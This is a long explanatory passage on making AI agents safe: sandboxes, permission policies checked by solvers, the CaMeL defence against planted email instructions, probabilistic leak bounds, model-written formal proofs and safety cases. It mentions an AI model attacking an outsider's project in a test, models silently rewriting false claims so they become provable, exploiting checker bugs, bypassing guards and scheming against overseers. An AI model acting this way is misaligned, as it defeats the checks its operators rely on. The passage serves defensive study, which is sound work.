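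In the earlier temperature example, the model gave the tokens "100", "140" and "50" scores of 6, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities were 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 percent. If the grammar allows only amounts up to 100, the software removes "140", so the model can't write it at any temperature. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which raises "100" to 99.3 percent and "50" to 0.7 percent.

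OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) compares training a model to follow a format with enforcing the format in software. Training alone brought one model to 93 percent on the company's test of complicated formats. The score was 100 percent when the software also blocked tokens that would break the format.

A grammar guarantees only the form of the output. It can ensure that a payment request contains an order number and an amount from 0 to 100, but not that the order number is correct. Two $60 refund requests on one order are each valid by themselves, so the grammar can't prevent them and the shop still needs the guard.

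Masking can produce a mistake that looks confident. Suppose the model gives a 99 percent probability to a reply the grammar doesn't allow, such as "I need to ask a colleague", and 1 percent to a refund. The software excludes the first reply and scales the refund's probability up to 100 percent, so the agent pays the refund. The programmers should therefore include "pass this to an employee" among the permitted outputs.

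### Isolation and permissions

An agent with a single payment tool is easy to guard, but many agents can run any command on a computer. These are usually isolated in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and no direct connection to anything else, and other software controls what passes in or out. The AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outsider's project lacked this isolation.

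NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, an open runtime of this type, enforces its rules outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't edit them. It also protects the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Microsoft took a similar approach with an agent that looks after cloud services. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that having people review each action is safe but leaves the agent little independence, while permanent credentials give it independence but are unsafe. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the runtime around it.

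Somebody still has to decide what the agent may do. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs. The developer of an ordinary phone app can list its permissions once because the app always does the same job, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text written by strangers. That text could influence any software that works out the new permissions from the whole conversation.

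The rules also have to describe actions in a form that shows what they do. An agent that operates a website through the screen produces clicks and keystrokes, and "click at position 412, 380" doesn't show a guard whether the click pays a refund or opens a help page. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a payment appears as a request to pay regardless of what the agent clicked.

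OpenShell's rules work at this level too. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* gives an example of a rule that lets the program `gh` send PUT requests, which create or replace files, to one folder of documentation on GitHub. If the agent tries something that no rule allows, OpenShell blocks the request and returns a structured description of what was missing. The agent can then propose a new rule, ideally a narrow one, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. The agent may attach its reasons, but the developer's approval applies to the rule, not the reasons. OpenShell loads the approved rule without restarting the sandbox.

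### Proving that a new policy allows nothing new

A long-running agent may need many such changes, and people are bad at spotting what a small edit to a list of rules will allow. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026), a September post from NVIDIA's OpenShell team, describes using a logic solver called Z3 to find out what an edit would allow. A logic solver takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Amazon had already used the same approach to check permissions in its cloud services.

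The rule for the documentation folder shows how a query works.

1. The programmers describe any network request by five variables: the program that sends it, the host it goes to, the port, the method (such as GET or PUT) and the path.
2. They turn the current policy into a formula C, which is true of exactly those requests that the policy allows. Here, C requires that the program is `gh`, the host is `api.github.com`, the port is 443, the method is PUT, and the path begins with `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/`.
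3. They turn the proposed policy into a formula N in the same way. Suppose someone has shortened the path so that it ends at `contents/`.
4. They ask the solver for a request that makes N true and C false, meaning one that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't.
5. The solver finds one, such as a PUT request to `contents/src/main.rs`. The edit would let the agent change the program's code as well as its documentation.

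Suppose instead that the proposed path is longer and ends in `contents/docs/guides/`. A request that the new policy allows but the old one forbids would need a path that begins with `contents/docs/guides/` but not with `contents/docs/`. No such path exists, so the solver finds that the formula has no solution. This proves that the new policy allows nothing new, even though the number of possible paths is unlimited and none has been tested.

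If the policies evaluate each request separately, a policy that allows no new request also allows no new sequence of requests, so the result covers plans of any length. The developers can also replace C with a maximum policy that their security team has approved. Proposals within this maximum could then take effect immediately, and people would have to review only the others.

Software can reliably compare permission policies because they are much simpler than programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always decide whether one arbitrary program allows something that another forbids. A policy language can avoid this limit by leaving out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyze. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason for adopting Cedar, an open language whose policies software can always compare. Christodorescu and colleagues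 had called for policy languages of this kind, so that people can work out how each added permission changes what an agent can do.

The proof compares two policies, so it doesn't show that the old one was safe. It also covers only the features that the formulas describe. If a policy contained a condition missing from the formulas, the solver might approve a change that added access, so a well-designed checker returns no verdict on such a policy.

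### Tracking which data may influence which action

Actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when information passes from one to another. An agent may need to read confidential files and send email, but its operator doesn't want it to email those files to strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues analyzed 11 real attacks on agents, and in most of them data ended up where it should not have gone.

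*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates the model that plans from the text that outsiders write. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to find the return label mentioned in the warehouse's latest email and send it to the customer on order 4417. CaMeL handles the request in three parts.

A privileged model reads the employee's request, and never the email. It writes a short program:

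```
mail    = latest_email("warehouse")
name    = extract(mail, "file name of the return label")
address = customer_email(4417)
send(address, attachment = open_file(name))
```

A second, quarantined model does the `extract` step. It reads the email and returns a file name, but it has no tools. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a line to the program, because the program already exists.

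The email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong file name, such as that of the payroll. So the third part, an interpreter made of ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before it runs `send`, it checks a policy. If the policy allows the agent to send a file only to people who may read it, and only the accountants may read the payroll, the interpreter blocks sending the payroll to anyone else, without having to recognize an attack.

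AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

Provable security matters because most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests. CaMeL's security depends on whether the interpreter works and the policies are right, not on which attacks the testers tried. The guarantee covers only forbidden actions and data transfers, so a misleading email can still make the agent give the employee a false summary.

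CaMeL's design also rules out some useful tasks. If an employee asks the agent to "do whatever the warehouse's email asks", nobody can write the program before reading the email. Agents that use a screen have this problem at nearly every step, since they normally look at the screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had a model plan all the branches before it saw anything an outsider might have written. The resulting agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, and note that such designs assume tools with clear meanings, like `send`.

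The refund agent needs a slightly different arrangement because here the shop doesn't trust the person making the request. The shop's programmers can write the program themselves. It would give the customer's message to a model without tools, which returns one of ten reasons for the refund, and then look up the order and calculate the amount in ordinary code. Whatever the customer writes, the rest of the program receives only one of ten values, so the shop can test how it handles each one. The model may still choose the wrong reason.

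### Rules that depend on uncertain judgments

CaMeL's policies rely on labels showing which files are confidential. Someone may have labeled the payroll file correctly, but a company often has to use a model to estimate the probability that a file contains personal data.

The simplest solution is a cut-off, where the guard treats any file with a probability below 50 percent as harmless. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, an agent tries to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45 percent chance of containing company secrets and the second a 25 percent chance. Both are below the cut-off, so the guard allows the transfer, but the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70 percent. The paper's method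 tracks the probabilities through everything the agent does with the data and applies the cut-off only at the end.

In the main example, an agent removes personal data from file A, combines the result with file B, and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the tool that removes the data fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails.

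If the three events were independent, the first route would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. The total probability would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2 percent.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues don't assume that such errors are independent, because they often have a common cause. If the tool misses an unusual type of account number in one file, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the tool fails 10 percent of the time and is run twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail only 1 percent of the time, but the second run may well miss whatever the first did, and then the risk is still 10 percent.

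So they calculate the worst case over every possible relationship between the events. Two events can happen together at most as often as the rarer one, so the first route has a probability of at most 0.1. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk is at most 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 percent. A guard that blocks anything with a risk of 30 percent or more would stop this email, but it would let the email through if it calculated the risk as though the events were independent.

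With more files, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false values for the facts, which is about 10^12 combinations for forty facts. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They proved that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it blocks everything the exact calculation would block, and possibly more.

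The researchers tried the approximation on sequences of commands from two agent benchmarks. It blocked every sequence whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98 percent of its blocks were correct. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On one of the benchmarks, the method with separate cut-offs caught only 70 to 94 percent of the risky sequences, depending on the limit. These percentages measure agreement with the exact calculation, not how many real leaks the guard would stop. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out sequences too long for the exact calculation.

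In real use, the probabilities have to come from an evaluation. The company tests its tool on files for which it knows the correct answers, then uses the highest failure rate that is still plausible, as in the third section. If the tool has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the guard would use 0.3 percent. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of that test. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't make the tool fail more often than it did in the test. This is reasonable for a company's own documents, but doubtful for files from strangers, given how easily attackers adapt to other models.

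The worst-case bound also becomes useless in long runs. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2 percent chance of being sensitive, the bound adds these chances to get 100 percent, and the guard blocks the transfer. If the files were independent, the true risk would be about 64 percent. Developers can tighten the bound if they know which errors tend to occur together and specify them.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

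A guard that rejects everything keeps an agent perfectly safe but prevents it from completing any work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, therefore uses the safe success rate. This is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without ever breaking a rule.

Blocking most unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely and correctly. In one study on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, guards blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, often because they went on to take other unsafe actions that the guards did not block. Guards that check actions at runtime are the most mature approach in the survey, and in one study of household agents they cut unsafe actions by 65 percent. But their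 guarantees generally cover single steps or short sequences, whereas a customer cares about the whole task.

The rules can also be written incorrectly. On one benchmark, models translated requirements from English into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning. A guard enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. If someone translated "at most $100 per order" as "at most $100 per refund", a solver could confirm that the software follows the translated rule, but a customer could still receive two $60 refunds for one order.

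Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that catches every violation, avoids false alarms, works at scale, keeps the meaning of the original requirement and leaves the agent useful. They also rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very weak, because each finding comes from one or two studies in narrow settings. The τ-bench result comes from a single study, and CaMeL's loss of 7 percentage points on AgentDojo suggests that other agents may lose much less of their usefulness.

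All these methods work on actions that somebody can describe in advance. The shop's guard can check an order number, an amount and the day's total because they are entries in a database, but the database doesn't show whether the jacket was torn. If the agent mistakes a complaint about late delivery for one about damage and pays $60, the guard allows the payment because it is within every limit. If the agent wrongly turns down a customer whose jacket arrived torn, it takes no action for the guard to check.

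## Can a model's output be proved correct when the model cannot?

The shop could build a guard for payments because it could write down the rule for them. The same idea works for some much larger outputs, including whole programs. If the shop asks a model to write its refund function, the programmers can prove properties of that function regardless of who wrote it, and the model can write the proof.

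### An untrusted author and a small checker

The work goes in four steps:

1. People write a specification in a formal language.
2. The model writes a program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker goes through the proof and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.
4. If a step fails, the checker rejects the proof, and the software sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

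A software team has to trust the proof checker but not the model, which may be random, opaque or even backdoored. An accepted proof covers the program, which then runs without the model. The guarantee doesn't extend to the next program the same model writes, which needs its own proof.

This approach depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) uses Sudoku as an example. A puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. Likewise, a model may need hundreds of attempts to find a proof, while the checker only has to follow the steps it receives. Kleppmann thinks it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

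Retrying is legitimate when a proof checker tests each output, although it was a poor way to raise an agent's score in the third section. If a model submits 100 wrong programs, a proof checker without bugs would reject them all. A grader that mistakenly accepts 2 percent of bad outputs, independently each time, would have an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one.

The checker protects the shop only against what the specification forbids. A function that always returns 0 would still satisfy the $100 rule from the first section. The programmers could also require the function to pay the full request whenever it fits within the limit. A function that met both requirements might still pay $40 of a $60 request when only $40 remains, so the shop has to decide whether to allow partial payments.

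### Outputs that people can specify

Mathematics fits this pattern especially well, because the statement of a theorem is the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the four-color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a proof that relied on computer calculation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines for the proof checker Rocq. Someone who doubts the theorem now only has to trust Rocq and read the formal statement and its definitions, rather than work through the cases.

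A model's code can be proved correct only if somebody can state exactly what it should do, as people can for sorting or compression. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple, well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, for which designers have guidelines, customers' wishes and taste, but no formula.

Much of the work people give to agents can't be proved correct from the output alone. Suppose a shop's agent negotiates with a supplier. Ordinary code can check that the agreed price is at most $50 a jacket, but a good deal is one close to the lowest price the supplier would have accepted, and nobody can work that out from the contract. Advice is hard to check for a similar reason, since whether a customer should repair a torn jacket or return it depends on how much they like it.

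Even code can lack a usable specification. Anthropic had this problem when Claude rewrote, from Python to Rust, part of the interface that customers' programs use to reach its models. Claude produced a first version of the core in about a week, but users of a live system come to rely on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all. The engineers therefore checked the new version against the old one. This differential testing, described in the fourth section, provided evidence about the requests they compared but did not prove that the new version handled other requests correctly.

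### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

People used to write nearly all program proofs themselves, which took a lot of work. Verifying the operating-system core seL4, for example, took 20 person-years, which Kleppmann calculates is half a person-day per line of code. The proof for the C compiler CompCert was eight times as long as the compiler's own code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

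In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). The theorems cover 239 entry points, which are short functions written for fuzzing that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library, for example as a file to read.

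A successful fuzzing run shows that the program didn't crash on any string the fuzzer tried. The theorem replaces those strings with all of them:

for every byte string x under 64 MB, the compiled program, when run on x, exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The number of possible input strings has over 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny share of them.

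The team needed a mathematical description of the computer to state this theorem. It covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and the relevant behavior of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the small core of the checker, checked them.

The fuzz tests already existed, so nobody had to work out a separate specification for each library. This made the project feasible on such a scale, but it also limits what the theorems cover. They show that a program never crashes, which can be true even of a program that reports every file it reads as empty.

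Attempting a proof can expose a bug that fuzzing has missed, as it did with the faulty refund function. Suppose a library reads a length from a file and copies that many bytes into a 100-byte buffer. If nothing in the code limits the length, Claude can't prove that the copy is safe. A fuzzer would probably find this bug if the copy always happened, but might miss it if the copy happened only when five unusual conditions were met. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

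The theorem about a library is false while the library contains such a bug, so any proof must be about a repaired version. EconoTimes also reports that some entry points remain unproved. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those entry points and the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The project produced about 900 times as much proof as seL4 and took only a few weeks, a small fraction of the time. But this comparison overstates the achievement, because the seL4 team proved that their code does exactly what its specification requires on every input, while the 239 theorems don't establish whether a library's output is right. Length is also a poor measure of a proof, since a shorter one that establishes the same thing is usually better.

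Models can prove stronger properties too. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the published standard. Google DeepMind went further in November. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

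### Verified against almost nothing

A program can pass a verifier even if nobody has stated what it should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have `ensures` clauses, which state what must be true of its result. If it has none, the verifier still checks some basic properties, such as whether the program always finishes.

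The researchers reproduced another team's method and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent. Only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs had any `ensures` clause, and 1.9 percent had one that referred to the separate file defining correct behavior.

Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. In the simplest failure, the specification file contains a good definition of "largest", but the method has no `ensures` clause, so the verifier never uses the definition. In a second failure, the method does refer to the definition, but the definition is too weak. In Dafny, this could look as follows:

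```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The definition accepts any result that isn't negative. For the list 5, 3, 7 the method returns 0, which is wrong, but the verifier correctly confirms that 0 ≥ 0. A proper definition has two parts:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
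  result in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
}
```

The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. Without the first condition, a method could return 1,000 for this list, and without the second it could return 5. With both, the verifier rejects the method that returns 0. It would also reject a correct method unless the specification required the list to be non-empty, because an empty list has no largest number.

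Of all the HumanEval programs, 92.6 percent passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, though nobody had proved them correct, so the 98 percent figure does not mean that 98 percent of the programs were wrong. Vempaty and colleagues caution that they tested only one model and that their check only looks for a name from the specification file. It therefore rejects a useful clause written directly in the program, such as "the result is twice the input", and accepts a named definition even if it is always true. They also note that the instructions they copied from the other team contained an example without an `ensures` clause, which the model may have imitated. They blame the practice of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate and do not fault the other team's method.

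The researchers' own system is stricter. It rejects any component without a clause that refers to the specification file, and the experiment required every component of a finished program to have a proof. Yet on one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48 percent) failed tests not shown to the model. On another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82 percent). Vempaty and colleagues treat these figures as rough evidence of faulty specifications, though some failures may have come from wrong tests or from the software that translated the programs from Dafny into Rust.

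The other 1,316 programs in the second set had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. The researchers then checked whether each program's formal specification matched the problem, partly by testing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs, about 41 percent, passed all the checks, and the rest had a detectable fault in their specification.

### Faithful copies and quiet corrections

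People often prove things about a description of a program instead of the program itself, and a model may write that description too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists ways this goes wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are needed, but their examples are concrete.

In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps several computers in agreement, which it does with a published method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models tested, nearly all the descriptions were grammatical, but they scored only about 46 percent on agreement with the real code.

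In another example, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, and asked for a formal version. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The model's version kept the false claim but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The researchers found this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translation model they tested.

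Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules to translate code into a formal language. People can prove the rules correct once, or at least fix an error for all programs by correcting the rules. An easier option is to run the translation and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applies that remedy on a large scale. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the standard program for running it. Andrews and Zhang had agents translate CPython's functions line by line into the proof language Lean and test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents attempted proofs only after this testing. A second agent reviewed each function, and 4,071 have passed, about 16 percent of the code. The work led to 418 bug reports, about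 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

Anthropic's project with Theorem also included a small Python interpreter with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on it and on CPython, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. The remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases. In both projects the proofs cover every input, but the match between the formal description and real Python was checked only on a sample.

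### Bugs in the parts everyone trusted

Verified software also fails when something in its trusted base fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers cooperate. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols, which the proofs covered. Most were at the border between verified and unverified code, where the proofs made false assumptions about the rest of the system.

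In a newer case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents proved other properties too. In April 2026 a researcher had Claude attack the code without telling it that the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude found no memory faults in the verified code during a night of fuzzing with over 105 million runs.

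It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which the agents had proved nothing about. This part reads a size from the file and tries to allocate that much memory, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashes the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, as the sum did in the faulty refund function. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger this.

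Checkers can have bugs, and these matter more when a model wrote the code being checked. The Rust compiler is a checker of sorts, because it is meant to reject any program that could use invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the risky part as "unsafe". The Linux kernel has a similar checker for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel.

In Anthropic's study of logic bugs from the fourth section, Claude found several dozen flaws in Rust and over 100 in the eBPF checker. Faisal describes a five-line Rust program that begins to refer to an element of a nested array but discards the inner array while calculating the element's position. The compiler accepts the program, which then reads memory it has already freed. This flaw dates from April 2019. Anthropic calls the Rust flaws bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because a programmer is unlikely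 to write such code by accident.

A model that makes thousands of attempts to get a program accepted is more likely to find such a gap, particularly if its training rewarded acceptance. This is a good reason to prefer a small proof checker to a large compiler. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker that is small and itself verified. Lean's users are more cautious. According to Keles, when they discuss new proofs they now consider whether a model has exploited a bug in the kernel, and a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate proofs.

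Engineers can also reduce how much they have to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program in machine code for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Engineers therefore don't have to trust the compiler, and the same method works for programs in any language. Anthropic and Theorem, who worked on machine code for RISC-V, still had to trust their descriptions of the processor and of Linux. Those descriptions leave out programs that do several things at once, code that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware.

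### The dispute over program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give people the confidence in programs that they give in mathematics. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it in their own work, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a machine a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also argued that specifications of real programs would themselves be long and complicated, and that programs change too often for their proofs to keep up.

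"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that nobody would read the proofs. No one will read 180 million lines of Rocq, but a small checker, which many people have studied, makes that unnecessary. The paper's objection that programs keep changing is also much weaker now that a model can write new proofs in weeks.

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes the renewed interest in formal verification mainly to AI coding. People understand less of the code that agents write, so they need some other reason to trust it. Agents also make proofs easier to produce, and once writing programs is fast, most of the remaining gains will come from making them correct.

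Kleppmann draws the most optimistic conclusion. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code, and he expects programmers eventually to stop looking at the AI-written code, just as they don't look at a compiler's output. He accepts that the difficulty will then move to the specification, but notes that writing one is far easier than writing the proof. He adds that models could help translate specifications from English, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable.

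Evidence since then suggests that this risk is larger than he thought. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them, but only 60.5 percent had the right meaning. In another study they cite, models that reviewed faulty specifications missed a quarter of the faults. Tolmach and Klaus agree that AI has made formal methods an excellent way to find bugs. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But they don't think the result establishes that the code is correct if a model writes the description, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two.

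Keles is also optimistic about the technique but not about how people describe it. A bug report is easy to trust because anyone can run the input and see the failure. A claim about all inputs can fail if a single definition is wrong, and few people can check the definitions. When researchers announced that seL4 or CompCert was verified, others could assume that the properties were worth proving, because experts had spent years on the work and risked their reputations, and colleagues then reviewed the result. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by 10 and the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, far more than those reviewers can check. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis feared something similar, though the text that goes unread is now the specification.

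Checking a specification is easier than checking a proof, because a specification can be much shorter. The shop's programmers can read the two-line definition of "largest" and argue about it, which they could never do with the proofs of 239 entry points. The case for relying on a model's proof is therefore strong when people have read a short specification, and weak when the model wrote a long one that nobody has read.

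Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. A bug in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, illustrates why. In October 2025 two companies announced a project to verify "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips" in the system. After the bug came to light, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. The shop could avoid such a misunderstanding by claiming only that its refund function never refunds more than $100 in total on an order if the payment records are accurate and requests arrive one at a time.

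## How are evaluation and guarantees combined when deciding whether to deploy?

Before the shop switches on its refund agent, it can combine the evaluation result with the guard's limit to estimate its possible losses. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day. It made no wrong payment in 100 random trials, so by the zero-failure bound its failure rate is at most about 3 percent. The guard limits refunds on each order to $100. If real customers resemble those in the test, the expected loss is at most about 10,000 × 0.03 × $100, or $30,000 a day.

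The guard caps losses at $5,000 a day, whatever the failure rate and whoever the customers are. If the shop cared only about money, it could skip the evaluation.

But a cap that limits the shop's losses can still harm its customers. Valid claims come to about $3,000 a day, or 30 cents per request on average. If the agent wrongly paid $100 on 3 percent of requests, that would add an average of $3 per request, and the total would reach the cap after about 1,500 requests. If requests were spread evenly over 24 hours, this would happen before 4 a.m., and everyone with a valid claim later that day would have to wait for an employee.

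Wrong payments must average no more than $2,000 a day to leave room for the $3,000 in honest claims. That is 20 payments of $100, or a failure rate of 0.2 percent. The shop needs about 1,500 trials without a failure to show that the rate is that low. In practice, it would want an even lower rate because claims vary from day to day.

The shop also needs an evaluation to measure how often the agent refuses valid claims. If it refuses 5 percent of them, the shop pays out less and its records look fine, so the grader needs labels showing which claims were valid.

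### Which evidence supports which claim

Engineers use a safety case to set out what evaluation and guarantees each contribute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The practice formally began in the United Kingdom and is now also used for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start the document early in development and maintain it until they retire the system.

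Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a proof or a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The shop's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | If the shop replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
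| The guard never approves more than $100 on an order or $5,000 in a day | Proof about the guard's code | Still valid |
| The agent can pay only through the guard, and the payment records are accurate | Tests and inspection of the installed system | Mostly valid, but needs new attempts to get around the guard |
| The agent pays wrongly on at most 0.2% of requests and refuses at most 2% of valid claims | Evaluation on random requests | Expired |
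| Requests still resemble those in the evaluation | Monitoring of real traffic | Continues |

The tests of the guard's installation are less reliable than they look. If the old model never found a way around the guard, it may not have tried many, and a more capable model might get around it by issuing gift cards. The evaluation of wrong payments doesn't apply to the new model at all, so the shop has to repeat its 1,500 trials, which costs $150 at 10 cents each. In the meantime, it can run the new model under a lower cap.

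The shop may not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company may update without notice. The shop could insist on a fixed version, or send the agent the same few hundred requests every night and watch for changes in its answers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety case specify the exact model version, tools and tasks it covers, and which changes require new evidence.

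### A worked case for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops a much more demanding case. In it, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write the code for its robots, which work beside people. The paper examines the danger of scheming, in which an agent pursues its own aims and hides this from the people overseeing it. The case's main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, including any updates in that time, is below 1 in 10,000.

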